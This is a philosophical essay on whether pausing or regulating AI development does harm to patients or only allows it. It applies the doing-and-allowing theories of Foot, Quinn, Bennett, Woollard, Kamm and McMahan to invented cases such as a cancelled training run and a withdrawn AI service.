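# Whether pausing or regulating AI does harm or allows it

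## The dispute and the terms it needs

Advanced AI may speed up medical research. If it does, slowing AI down will delay some treatments, and patients will die who would otherwise have lived. A slowdown is any pause, delay, limit or ban on AI development, whoever imposes it. People who favour a slowdown can accept that it may lead to such deaths and still disagree with its critics about how to describe them. They can disagree about whether whoever slowed AI harmed the patients, and perhaps killed them, or whether disease killed the patients and whoever slowed AI failed to save them. The distinction matters because, according to many moral theories, doing harm requires a far stronger reason than allowing it.

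The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the first view in an extreme form. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023 (quoted by 404 Media). He also called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). "Any deceleration" includes a company's decision to stop its own work as well as regulation. "Murder" combines several claims, since a murderer kills rather than only letting someone die, usually means to kill, and has no adequate justification. A reader could accept one of these claims about a slowdown and reject the others.

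### The surgeon and the retired scientist

A more careful argument took place in 2026, in the comments on a working paper. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Matthew Barnett, who writes in favour of accelerating AI, praised the paper for pointing out that a pause "would likely cause grave harm to billions of currently living people".

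Another commenter objected to the word "harm", arguing that a cancer patient would sue the factory whose carcinogen gave him the disease, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure or the agency that turned down the grant. Barnett replied that someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint from performing a life-saving operation harms the patient, and that a government that blocks AI companies by force likewise harms the people whom their medicines would have saved. He distinguished this from merely choosing not to advance medicine, so he does not go as far as Andreessen. On his account, a company that stopped voluntarily would only be declining to contribute.

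His opponent agreed that the gunman does harm but denied that force explains why. A surgeon who walks away in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, yet uses no force. Someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist but, the opponent argued, does not harm the people whom the scientist's later discoveries might have helped. If both judgements are right, force is neither necessary nor sufficient for harming the people who go without help.

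Barnett thought the talk of lawsuits was irrelevant. He conceded that he could never sue policymakers over the death, but he was asking whether it is a harm that people should try to mitigate. The other commenter then agreed that someone who dies suffers a harm, but held the disease responsible for it, not the regulator. The commenter argued that patients have no right to the results of a scientist's work unless public money has already paid for it, and that most people, asked what killed a sick person, would name the illness. Writing that regulation would "cause" grave harm therefore places an unfair burden on its supporters, the commenter argued, because people demand a stronger justification for policies that do harm than for policies that fail to prevent it. The commenter would have accepted the statement that heavy regulation has a cost in human lives.

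Much of this exchange depends on two senses of "harm". In the first, death harms the person who dies, whatever causes it. Barnett's remark that he would still be dead, however anyone described it, establishes harm in this sense, and by the end nobody in the exchange denied it. The second sense is harm that another person does, and only harm in this sense requires a stronger justification. The evidence from lawsuits does little to show whether someone did the harm, because a patient's power to sue depends on legal duties and immunities that a legislature could change without changing who killed whom.

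Barnett's case for acceleration doesn't depend on the further claim that a ban would cause grave harm. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that faster medical progress might save nearly a billion people who would otherwise die in those ten years. This comparison of outcomes gives the same result whether those deaths count as harm done or harm allowed. So the commenter was right that "cause grave harm" adds a claim beyond the number of lives lost. It is harder to say whether that claim is true of a ban, and the answer depends on what counts as doing harm.

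### Doing, allowing and the doctrine

To do harm is to bring it about, while to allow harm is to fail to prevent harm that has another source. In both cases, the person could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. For example, a bystander who watches a swimmer drown may have been able to save him, but still only allowed his death. Showing that patients would have lived without a ban therefore does not show that the people who imposed it did them harm rather than allowed it.

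The doctrine of doing and allowing is the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, reject it, and almost all non-consequentialists accept it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. The doctrine also matters outside AI policy. If it is false, it is hard to object to active euthanasia wherever passive euthanasia is permissible, or to excuse rich countries for failing to prevent the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition and measles.

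A standard case for the doctrine concerns a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. One person lies trapped on the only road, and the driver can reach the five in time only by running him over. Most people judge that the driver may not do this. Now suppose the road is clear and the one person is drowning somewhere else, too far away for the driver to save him as well as the five. Here the driver may save the five and leave the one to die. In both cases five people would live and one would die, but the driver would kill the one in the first case and let him die in the second. The doctrine explains by this distinction why only the second is permissible.

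Philosophers often trace the doctrine to the difference between negative rights, which are rights not to be interfered with, and positive rights, which are rights to be given aid. The man trapped on the road has a negative right that the driver not crush him, the five have at most a positive right to the driver's help, and negative rights generally take more to override. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn both defended the doctrine this way, and Quinn also argued for the priority of negative rights. If others could destroy the trapped man's body whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over it. His body, in Quinn's words, would seem "to belong to the human community", which could use it as the overall balance of interests required. A person's body is his own only if his say over it sometimes prevails against the greater needs of others.

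Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this argument does not single out negative rights. Giving priority to rights that concern the upper half of the body would also avoid conflicts between rights, and she thinks the rationale for that absurd rule is no worse than Quinn's. Her objection shows a gap in one defence of the doctrine, but it does not show that the judgement about the driver is wrong.

The disagreement over a slowdown is easier to identify in terms of rights. A company has a negative right, of some strength, to do its research without state interference. A patient who hopes for a cure seems to have, at most, a positive right to it, which is roughly what Barnett's opponent maintained. The gunman example is awkward for that position, because the patient on the operating table appears to have a complaint against the gunman, separate from any the surgeon has.

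### Neighbouring distinctions

The distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the one between acting and failing to act, though the two are easy to confuse and usually coincide. There are apparent exceptions in both directions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one of each. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing something else to spoil it. A donor who phones her attorney to cancel a standing payment has acted, but if a child who depended on the money then starves, she may only have let the child die. Philosophers dispute both examples. Even so, it is unsafe to infer that a pause does harm because somebody signed an order, or that it merely allows harm because the order was to stop.

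Whether someone intends a death is also a separate question from whether they cause it or allow it. A motorist who hits a pedestrian without noticing her has killed her without intending to. A man who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. The regulators Andreessen had in mind at worst foresee the deaths of patients and do not intend them. So "murder", in its ordinary sense, would probably be the wrong word for what they do even if "killing" were the right one.

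The certainty of an outcome also does not determine whether someone does harm or allows it. A poisoner whose doses have a 20% chance of failing still kills if they work, while someone who fails to water a plant that no one else can water guarantees its death but only allows it. Both the cures AI might bring and the catastrophes it might cause are uncertain. If a catastrophe occurs, the developer cannot rebut the claim that it did harm by arguing that the outcome was unlikely. Nor can a critic prove that a regulator did harm, rather than allowed it, just by showing that deaths were sure to follow.

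The most damaging confusion in political argument is to treat the doctrine as a ranking of blame. Some killings are permissible, as in self-defence, and some cases of letting die are appalling, as when parents do not feed their children. James Rachels's well-known argument against the doctrine uses a pair of cases that seem equally bad. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn replied that the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so both may be equally wicked. He compared the right to keep the police out of one's home with the right to keep out ordinary citizens. The right against the police is easier to override because they more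 often have good reason to enter, but when they break in without one, the wrong is at least as great as when an ordinary citizen does.

Whether a slowdown does harm or allows it likewise affects how strong a reason it needs, but doesn't determine whether it is justified. There may be a strong enough reason for a slowdown that does harm. A slowdown that allows harm can be justified by a weaker reason, but it still needs one, because a government that let thousands of people die for a trivial reason would deserve condemnation.

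### An example with invented figures

An artificial case shows how much can depend on the classification. All of its figures are invented. A developer is training a model that has a 10% chance of yielding a new treatment, and the treatment would save 100,000 lives a year. Nobody else is close to finding it. A one-year delay therefore costs, in expectation:

0.10 × 100,000 = 10,000 lives.

Going ahead now also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model will kill 100 million people, and a year of further safety work would remove that risk entirely. The expected deaths from going ahead are:

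1/10,000 × 100,000,000 = 10,000 lives.

The two courses are equal in expected lives. Somebody averse to rare catastrophes might still prefer delay, but the example sets attitudes to risk aside. The doctrine can break the tie. If going ahead would do harm and delay would only allow disease to take its course, delay is easier to justify. If delay would harm the patients and going ahead would only allow the accident, going ahead is easier to justify. If both courses would do harm, or both would only allow it, the doctrine doesn't favor either.

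Frances Kamm gives a case with the same structure but without the probabilities. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a side track where five others are standing. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander could properly be indifferent between the two tracks. Kamm thinks it clear that he must leave the trolley alone. When the side track holds only one person, many people judge that he may turn it, so the doctrine does not forbid every killing that saves a greater number. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander into the discussion, later came to think he may not turn it even in that case.

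Exact ties are rare outside philosophy, but the classification can matter even when the expected harms are far from equal. Suppose, crudely, that doing harm needs five times the justification of allowing it. If going ahead would lead to 10,000 expected deaths, the classification could reverse the verdict wherever delay would lead to between 2,000 and 50,000. Below that range delay is justified even if it does harm and going ahead only allows it, and above that range delay is unjustified even if it only allows harm and going ahead does it. The factor of five is also invented, and defenders of the doctrine need not believe in any fixed multiplier. Kamm, for example, holds that a moral factor can carry different weight in different contexts.

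The example has four versions, which differ in who does what:

- The cancelled run: the developer stops training the model for a year of its own accord.
- The forbidden run: the developer wants to continue, and a state forbids it to do so for a year.
- The withdrawn service: the model is already treating patients, and someone switches it off.
- The repealed rule: a state lifts a safety rule that had been holding the model back, and the model then harms people.

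The first three cases match ones from the exchange between Barnett and his opponent. The developer in the cancelled run resembles the scientist who retires early, Barnett would say the state in the forbidden run resembles the gunman, and whoever switches off the service resembles the surgeon who leaves mid-operation. The repealed rule has no counterpart in that exchange, because the loss comes from speeding AI up. The legislators who repeal the rule do not attack anyone, and if that is enough for them to count as merely allowing harm, the doctrine restricts them less than many critics of deregulation suppose. But some philosophers doubt that a state may rely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a private person can.

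## How the main theories separate doing from allowing

The cancelled run looks like the easiest of the four versions to classify. A developer that stops its own work seems only to allow the patients' deaths. Five philosophers have proposed tests that support this judgement for different reasons, but two of the tests support it only if the model still needed the developer's work.

### Foot: who started the fatal sequence

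Foot begins *Killing and Letting Die* with coroners' verdicts, each of which identifies one sequence of events that led to a death. We can then ask who started that sequence. Someone who poisons a drink, for example, starts the sequence that kills the drinker. Foot distinguishes four ways a person can be related to a harmful sequence. They can initiate it, sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped, enable it by removing a barrier that would have halted it, or forbear to prevent it when they could have stepped in. Foot counts initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it.

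In the cancelled run, the cause of death is the disease. The developer did not give anyone the disease, so it did not initiate the harmful sequence. It did not sustain the sequence either, because cancelling a training run does nothing to keep the disease going. A finished treatment would be a barrier to the disease, but the developer has not finished one and so has none to remove. The developer therefore forbears to prevent the deaths. Even if a half-trained model counted as a barrier, cancelling the run would be enabling, which Foot still classes as allowing.

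Quinn objected that people can allow harm where no threat yet exists. In his example, a man usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man let him die, yet it is odd to say the neighbour was in danger while the furnace was still burning. The objection matters here because some of the people who die during the year of delay will be healthy on the day the developer stops.

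Fiona Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, replies that the distinction depends on whether the harmful sequence is appropriately independent of the agent, not on when it starts. If a rescuer drives past a man trapped below a boulder, she allows his death whether the boulder starts rolling before she passes or hours afterwards. The same test applies to a disease that patients have yet to catch. Woollard admits that this leaves Foot's account incomplete. "Independent" cannot mean causally independent, because people who allow a harm could usually have prevented it, and Foot does not give another meaning.

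Foot's account of why the distinction matters has a gap too. She rests it on the priority of negative over positive rights, but Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, objects that she only illustrates this priority with cases and never explains it. Liu explains it by comparing the evils involved in killing and letting die. Killing someone takes away her life and her authority over it, and also interferes unjustly with that authority. Letting her die involves the two losses without the interference, as with the patients in the cancelled run. This explanation works only if unjust interference is an evil in itself. Liu argues that it is, using the example of a neuroscientist who tries to control someone's mind with a device that doesn't work. The victim has a complaint even though she has lost nothing.

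### Quinn: the most direct contribution

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a different version of the doctrine, in which harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. An agent does harm if the agent's contribution that most directly explains the harm is an action, and allows it if that contribution is an inaction. A contribution is indirect when it explains the harm only by explaining something else the agent did or failed to do.

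Cancelling a run involves actions, such as holding a meeting, typing a command and moving staff to other work. But these actions explain the patients' deaths only by explaining why the developer did not finish the model and find the treatment. The developer's most direct contribution is an inaction, so on Quinn's account it allows the deaths. This assumes that finishing would have taken more work. If the run would have finished and delivered the treatment without anyone's help, the stop command looks like the most direct contribution. It would then resemble removing a net from under a falling man, which Quinn's account counts as doing harm.

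Quinn also holds that a person can kill by doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which you are on a train heading towards some drowning people you want to save, and you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run on to reach the drowning people. On Quinn's view, you kill the person on the track, because the train is acting as your agent and taking you where you want to go. If you had some other reason for not stopping it, and would not have minded if another passenger had done so, you would only have let the person die.

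A developer that pauses for safety is not using the disease in this way, and would presumably be glad if another laboratory found the treatment in the meantime. If a company cancelled the run because it sold the existing drug and wanted the disease to keep spreading, it would be using the disease roughly as the passenger uses the train. Quinn might then have to say that the company kills. Kamm, in *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, rejects this part of his theory. She does not think an intention can put an omission in the same category as an act.

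Quinn argues that a person's body must be his own, and that negative rights exist to give him a say over what is done to it. A right against something being done to his body therefore lapses if he wants it done. These rights can't protect every wish he has about his body, because people's wishes conflict, as when Susan wants to marry Paul but he doesn't want to marry her. Quinn gives precedence to a person's wish to keep others from doing things to his body. In the case of the cancelled run, nobody proposes to do anything to the patients' bodies, so this argument gives the developer no reason to carry on, but it doesn't rule out a duty to help.

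Bennett objected that Quinn's test only works for people who already know which ways of behaving are actions. Pushing a boulder, for example, could be described as failing to leave it where it is. The same problem arises for a pause, since "cancelling" sounds like an action and "not continuing" like an inaction. Woollard suggests checking whether the relevant fact would still hold if the agent had never existed. If the developer had never existed, it would still be true that the developer did not finish the model, so by this test not finishing is an inaction.

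### Bennett: how many alternatives would have avoided the harm

Bennett's own test, in *Morality and Consequences* (1980), avoids the word "action" and instead considers all the ways an agent could have moved. The agent's relevance to a harm is positive if most of those movements would have avoided it, and negative if most would have led to it. In Bennett's example, a vehicle stands on a slope above a cliff. John might push it over, kick away a rock that would have stopped it, or fail to put a nearby rock in its path. Very few of the ways John could move would push the vehicle or dislodge the rock, so his relevance is positive in both of those cases. Nearly all of them would fail to put a rock in the vehicle's path, so in the third case his relevance is negative.

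Bennett measures how specific a description is, because there are infinitely many possible movements on each side and he cannot count them. For example, drifting north-east at 5 miles an hour and drifting south-west at 7, with the same margins of error, are equally specific and take up equal shares of the possibilities.

On Bennett's account, whether the cancellation does harm or allows it depends on whether the work needs the engineers that morning. If it does, almost anything else they might do that day, such as sleeping or fishing, would also leave the model unfinished. The developer's relevance to the deaths is then negative, which in ordinary terms means the developer allows them. If the computers are already running and need no help, sleeping or fishing would leave the run intact, and only the few movements that enter the stop command would end it. Bennett would then have to class the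 cancellation with kicking away the rock, as doing harm. Real projects probably mix the two cases, because a treatment still needs trials and manufacture after the computers have finished.

Probability also complicates the verdict. Bennett says that if withholding a medicine raises a patient's chance of dying this week from 0 to 10%, whoever withheld it has not let the patient die, even if the patient dies. Cancelling the run also raises the chance of death by only ten points, from 90% to 100%, for a patient whom the treatment would have saved. On Bennett's usage, then, the developer may be negatively relevant to the deaths without having let anyone die.

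Bennett's test gives strange results in cases about keeping still. In a case Bennett himself supplies, Henry sits in a sealed room where metallic dust hangs in the air. If he stays still, the dust will settle, close a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent this, so on Bennett's test Henry does harm by sitting still. Quinn adds a case in which a motion detector will set off a bomb and kill Bill if Henry moves at all. Now nearly everything Henry could do would kill Bill, so on Bennett's test he merely allows Bill's death if he waves an arm. Quinn thinks both verdicts are wrong, and he thinks our moral judgements support him, since Henry may sit still in the dust if that is the only way to save five other people, but may not wave at the detector to save five.

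Bennett answers that people can do harm by keeping still, as when someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest and stays there while she suffocates. He says we have learned to associate stillness with allowing because cases where stillness is almost the only way to produce a result are contrived. This is a fair reply to the dust case but a less convincing one to the detector case, in which Henry sets off a bomb by waving.

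Frances Howard-Snyder's assassin case is harder for Bennett. Sassan shoots Victor dead while a second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would have left Victor dead anyway, so on Bennett's test he merely allowed the death. Bennett replied that Sassan was still positively relevant to Victor's dying at that precise moment. Howard-Snyder changed the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same instant, and the reply no longer works. A developer whose model kills people is in Sassan's position if it defends itself by saying that a competitor was about to release the same model. This problem doesn't arise for the cancelled run, because nobody else is close to the treatment.

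### Woollard: a chain that reaches the victim

In a 2015 book, Woollard went back to Foot's sequences and tried to say what makes someone's behaviour part of one. Blair (2015) explains in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* that Woollard's theory depends on "substantial" facts, which are facts about some change or addition to the world. All positive facts are substantial. A negative fact is substantial only if it runs contrary to what people normally presuppose, as when an actor does not turn up for a performance. An agent does harm if a complete chain of substantial facts runs from her behaviour to a harmful effect on something that belongs to the victim, such as his body. If a non-substantial fact breaks the chain, she allows the harm. The one exception is that the absence of a barrier counts as substantial if the barrier belonged to the victim, or if he had a claim to it based on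 something other than need.

In the cancelled run, the chain starts with two positive facts: the managers order a stop, and the computers halt. The next fact, that no treatment exists that year, is negative. The disease then progresses and the patients die. The chain breaks at the missing treatment because people don't normally presuppose a treatment that has never existed. The patients don't own the treatment, and needing it, however desperately, doesn't give them the kind of claim that would repair the chain. The developer therefore allows the deaths, though the answer might be different if the patients had a contract for the treatment.

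Blair tests the theory with a case in which X pushes Y's car down a slope. The car starts a landslide, which sweeps away a rock that would have stopped the car, and Y goes over a cliff. X plainly kills Y, yet the chain from the push to the death runs through the absence of the rock. Woollard replies that Y's death would still have depended on the push if somebody else had moved the rock. In real cases of allowing, the agent's behaviour contributes to the outcome only through the absence. Cancelling the run meets this condition, because the deaths would not have depended on the cancellation if the model had been going to fail anyway.

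Blair then considers an ordinary stabbing, in which Smith stabs Jones in the heart and Jones dies because no blood reaches his brain. If something else had already stopped the blood, the stabbing would have made no difference, so it too contributes to the death only through an absence. Woollard could say that the absence of blood flow is contrary to normal presuppositions. But Blair doubts that this would cover a place where stabbings are common, or a war zone where people are used to bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air. Whoever sets off such a bomb does harm, even if people have come to expect it. Woollard's exception for barriers partly answers the objection, since Jones's blood belongs to Jones, but the objection has more force in the bomb case because nobody owns the air.

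Normal presuppositions also affect how the cancelled run is classified. If people came to take a steady supply of AI-made treatments for granted, the absence of one could become contrary to those presuppositions. A developer that stopped then would be closer to doing harm than one that stopped today, even though both had done the same thing.

Woollard argues that the distinction matters because it protects people from two kinds of imposition. Causal imposition is behaviour that intrudes on what belongs to another person, and normative imposition is a moral requirement to put one's body or belongings at the service of another person's needs. A person's car isn't really hers if others may take it apart whenever they need to, or if she must check that nobody needs it more before she drives to work. For anything to belong to her, she needs protection against both kinds of imposition, so others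 may not harm her and she may sometimes allow harm to them. This partly answers Howard-Snyder's objection to Quinn, because it ties the priority of negative rights to what ownership involves, whereas a rule favouring the upper half of the body has no such basis.

By the same reasoning, a duty to keep training for the patients' sake would be a normative imposition on the developer, though that does not rule out every such duty. Woollard thinks people who are personally involved in an emergency must make substantial one-off sacrifices to save strangers, and that people must also make smaller, regular contributions to continuing need.

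### Kamm: what the victim would have had anyway

Kamm's theory concerns what the victim loses and whether he would have had it without the agent's help. When an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only life that he would have had through the agent's help at that time, and saving him would impose on the agent. Kamm thinks both features make letting die easier to justify, because people have a stronger claim to what they have independently of someone than to what they could get only through that person's efforts.

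The cancelled run has both features. The extra years of life would have come from the developer's model, and securing them would have meant making the developer carry on. The developer also isn't the original cause of the deaths, as it would be if it had spread the disease. Kamm counts ending one's own lifesaving aid as letting die, even when ending it takes an act. So it should not matter to her whether the run needed more work or would have finished by itself.

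Kamm concludes that some killings have practically the same moral weight as letting someone die. Suppose a patient survives only on an agent's life support, and the agent ends the aid by injecting a lethal poison. The agent kills the patient, because the poison is a new cause of death. But as in letting die, the patient loses only the time that the life support would have given her, and the alternative was to make the agent continue it. If the patient could have lived for a while unaided and the agent killed her during that time, the moral weight would be different, because she would lose life that the agent had not been providing. So to show that a pause needs the heavier justification, a critic would have to prove both that it kills and that the victims lost something they had independently of whoever paused.

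Kamm also bases the constraint against harming people on their high moral worth. Woollard asks why protection against being harmed should reflect that worth better than protection against being left to suffer avoidable harm. Kamm's article contains a possible answer. We have to think of people as separate before we can think of them as linked, so an attack on someone's independence threatens something more basic than a refusal of help does. Kamm thinks this is true even where the victim has a right to the help. On her view, a bodyguard who lets her employer drown because a rescue would take too much effort does less wrong than someone who drowns a stranger because avoiding it would take the same effort. But it would take further argument to show that what we must think of first also matters most.

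### How far the five agree

Under all five tests, cancelling the run counts as allowing harm if the treatment still needed the developer's work, the patients had no prior claim to it, and the developer did not stop in order to let the disease spread. If the run would have delivered the treatment without further work from the developer, Quinn and Bennett imply that the developer does harm by stopping it, while Foot, Woollard and Kamm do not. Whether the patients had a prior claim matters most in Woollard's test, and only in Quinn's does the developer's motive matter.

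The agreement is weaker evidence than five independent verdicts would be, because these philosophers worked from many of the same examples and each wanted a test that counts failing to rescue a drowning man as allowing his death. Their reasons also diverge when someone other than the developer ends the work. Kamm's two features fit the developer in the cancelled run far better than the state in the forbidden run, because the state was never going to provide the help that the patients lose.

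### The sceptics

Some philosophers think the distinction between doing and allowing doesn't matter morally. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, James Rachels argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them, though he concedes that this may seem wildly implausible at first. Foot did find it implausible. She points out that we think it worse to murder someone for the price of a winter coat than to buy the coat with money meant for Oxfam.

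She also answers Rachels's example of the two cousins in the bath. Smith breaches a duty not to kill, while Jones, who watches the boy drown, breaches duties of charity and of care for children. These wrongs may be equally bad in this case but not in others. In the case of the hurrying driver, the needs of the five override his duty to rescue the one, but they don't override his duty to avoid running the one over.

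Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are equally bad even in the bathroom case. She imagines that the child could still be saved by killing the wrongdoer, and thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. A sceptic might reply that Jones is required to do less only because he shares responsibility with whatever put the child in danger. Kamm answers that sharing responsibility does not reduce what someone must do to help. If two people jointly try to kill someone and only one of them is around to help the victim, that one must make the whole effort.

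Shelly Kagan shares Rachels's scepticism about the distinction but rejects his argument. He denies that one matched pair of cases can support a general conclusion, because that inference assumes that moral factors add up, when they might multiply or combine in some other way. He is sceptical because the tests for separating doing from allowing fail. On one test, a person does harm when the victim would have been better off had that person never existed. Suppose a prince squanders his inheritance and starves after his elder brother, the king, refuses him food. Without the brother, the prince would have had the throne, so the test implies that the king killed him, when he only let him die. Kagan works through further tests until he reaches one on which people do harm whenever it would not have happened had they reacted differently. That test counts anyone who watches a swimmer drown, and could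 have saved him, as doing harm, so it no longer separates doing from allowing.

Liu replies that many concepts, such as knowledge, are hard to define exactly, and that we don't give them up for that reason. But Liu agrees that the doctrine would be in serious trouble if nobody could explain why the distinction matters.

Bennett thinks that the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight in itself. On his test, an agent allows a harm if most of the other things they could have done would also have led to it, and he finds it obvious that this fact alone could not make anyone less to blame. He then argues that no rival way of drawing the distinction does better. He suggests that we think allowing harm is less blameworthy because harms we allow are usually harder to avoid. A developer can save the patients only by completing a demanding project, and on Bennett's view the developer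 could be less to blame for not saving them because of that difficulty, but not because it only allowed the harm.

Kamm replies by comparing two cases that involve equal effort and risk. If someone is lying on the easy road, a driver may have to take a very dangerous road instead to avoid killing him. She need not take the same dangerous road to rescue a dying stranger. Only the duty not to kill requires her to accept that effort and risk. Samuel Scheffler gives a more general reply, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that people who hold themselves to any moral requirement take special responsibility for regulating their own conduct, which already involves treating what they do differently from what they merely allow. Even if he is right, this does not show how much more justification is needed for doing harm than for allowing it.

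If the sceptics are right, the tie in the invented example remains, since the developer cannot give the expected deaths from delay less weight just because it would be allowing them.

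## Withdrawing aid and halting research already under way

In the withdrawn service, the model is already treating patients when someone switches it off. This is harder to classify than the cancelled run because it has features of both doing and allowing harm. Switching the service off is an act, and the patients would have lived if the person had done nothing. But they die of their disease, as they would have if nobody had built the service.

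Quinn and Bennett count every active removal of support as doing harm, while most readers take Foot to count every such removal as allowing harm. Each view looks wrong in some of the cases philosophers use to test it.

### The net, the respirator, the village and the gallows

In a case devised by Jeff McMahan, a man leaps from a burning building. A firefighter sets up a net beneath him and runs off to help elsewhere, but the man's enemy pulls the net away and the man dies. McMahan thinks the enemy kills him. If the firefighter instead moves the net himself to catch two people jumping from another building, McMahan thinks the firefighter only lets the first man die.

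A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five. In another case, a donor has given his accountant full power of attorney. The donor learns that, because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away 10% of the donor's income to save people in a remote village. He telephones to stop the payment. In a third case, an innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor.

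According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctor and the donor seem clearly to allow harm, while the enemy and whoever pulls the lever seem clearly to do it. Samuel Rickless, who defends Foot's answer, argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. He thinks a passer-by who moved the net to save five others would only be allowing the first man's death.

Woollard replies in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* with a pair of cases that involve no malice. A man moves a net away from a falling person to save his wife, who is at the top of another burning building. If the net is his own, he allows the person's death by refusing to let them use it, but if it belongs to the person falling, he does harm. His motive is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

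Not everyone shares Woollard's judgement about the first of these cases. Suppose the owner takes back his net only because the heat might damage its expensive frame. Kai Draper says of a very similar case that the owner is "quite clearly a murderer". Woollard suggests that people react this way because the owner has to act for the man to die, and that the difference between acting and not acting matters morally in itself. If she is right, a company that switches off a working service may need a better reason than a company that never launched one, even if switching it off only allows deaths.

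### McMahan's rule

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) proposes that removing a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if and only if the person who removes the barrier also provided it, and it either needs more from them to keep working or is not yet operating. Otherwise, removing it does harm.

An enemy who removes the net kills the man, because he did not provide it. A firefighter who removes a net he provided himself, before it has caught anyone, lets the man die. A doctor who turns off a respirator withdraws aid that is already operating, but the doctor connected it and the patient still depends on the hospital's resources. A donor who cancels a gift withdraws money that has not yet reached the village.

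McMahan gives the reasoning behind the rule in a later book, *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). Someone who withdraws aid that he is still providing stops saving the other person, and not saving a person is letting him die. Suppose a swimmer is pulling a drowning man to shore when the man panics and threatens to drown them both, so the swimmer pushes him away. If the swimmer had never helped, he would have let the man die, and McMahan thinks it absurd that trying to help should make him a killer. But a worker who sealed a cracked pipe at a chemical factory, and removes the seal years later, kills anyone who dies from the escaping chemicals. He provided the seal, but by the time he removed it, the people it protected needed nothing more from him.

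In McMahan's unusual sense of "self-sustaining", a machine that runs for months without attention is still not self-sustaining if it uses the provider's resources, which can include their body, money or political power. He also lets one person act for another, so a doctor who disconnects a machine at the provider's request lets the patient die, as does a doctor on the next shift who takes over the case. If the provider created the danger, withdrawing protection is still letting die, but it turns the earlier act into a killing.

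The gallows case is a problem for this rule. If the agent who pulls the lever owns the trapdoor, the man is standing on a barrier that the agent provides using their own property, so the rule seems to imply that the agent only lets him hang. McMahan could answer that a hangman who tied the noose had created the danger, but this would not cover a trapdoor owner who finds a stranger's victim already standing there.

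Rickless says that opening the trapdoor starts the fatal sequence, since no threat was under way before. McMahan cannot easily use this answer, because he argues against Foot that people can let someone die even when the only threat he faces is his dependence on them, as when parents don't feed their baby. A better explanation may be that owning the floor under someone's feet doesn't always count as aiding him.

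### Whether the rule is neutral

McMahan wants to classify acts without first deciding whether they are wrong. If we call an act a killing because we condemn it, we cannot then explain why it is wrong by saying it is a killing. McMahan thinks people make this mistake when they say that a mother who lets her baby starve has killed it.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu accuse McMahan of making the same mistake in reverse. His rule depends on which resources "properly belong to the Provider", and *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) argues that these are the resources the provider may rightfully use. Persson and Savulescu suspect that McMahan classifies an owner's withdrawal of aid as letting die because he already thinks it permissible.

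On Persson and Savulescu's test, people let something happen only if it was going to happen unless something changed, and they decided not to change anything. Taking away a net or a feeding tube changes something, so it causes the death, whoever owns the equipment. In 1993 Britain's Law Lords allowed doctors to remove the feeding tube of Tony Bland, a patient in a persistent vegetative state, and treated the removal as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu say that it caused his death, whereas failing to replace an empty bag of nutrition would have let him die. They don't conclude that the doctors acted wrongly, because they think the distinction between causing a death and letting it happen has no moral importance.

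They also point out that McMahan's rule has a strange implication, which he partly accepts. If a man takes all the fish out of his aquarium, the rule implies that he lets the ones he bred die but kills any that slipped in from the sea.

The charge of circularity goes slightly too far, because owning something doesn't make every use of it permissible. The man who saves his net's frame at the cost of a life acts wrongly with his own property, so McMahan's rule does not simply label permissible withdrawals as letting die. But applying the rule requires first knowing who owns what, and that could be disputed for an AI service. If public money paid for the research, or the model was trained on patients' records, patients may say that the service is partly theirs. McMahan's rule can't classify the withdrawal until someone settles that claim.

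McMahan himself warned in 1993 that the intuitions behind the distinction might not be "so well grounded as one could wish". In the article's closing passage, which the quotation page *doing and allowing* reproduces, he considers a choice between killing one person and letting two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole life.

### What the patients had before

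When a developer ends its own service, both of Kamm's reasons why letting die is easier to justify than killing seem to apply. The patients lose only life that the service was giving them, and keeping it running would impose on the developer. But the first reason is weaker if the service has replaced something else.

Suppose an older drug would save 600 of 1,000 people with a fatal disease, and the AI service saves 900. If the developer withdraws the service and the patients return to the older drug, 300 more die, all of whom owed their survival to the service. But if the drug's maker has closed after its customers left, 900 more die, including 600 who would have lived if the service had never existed.

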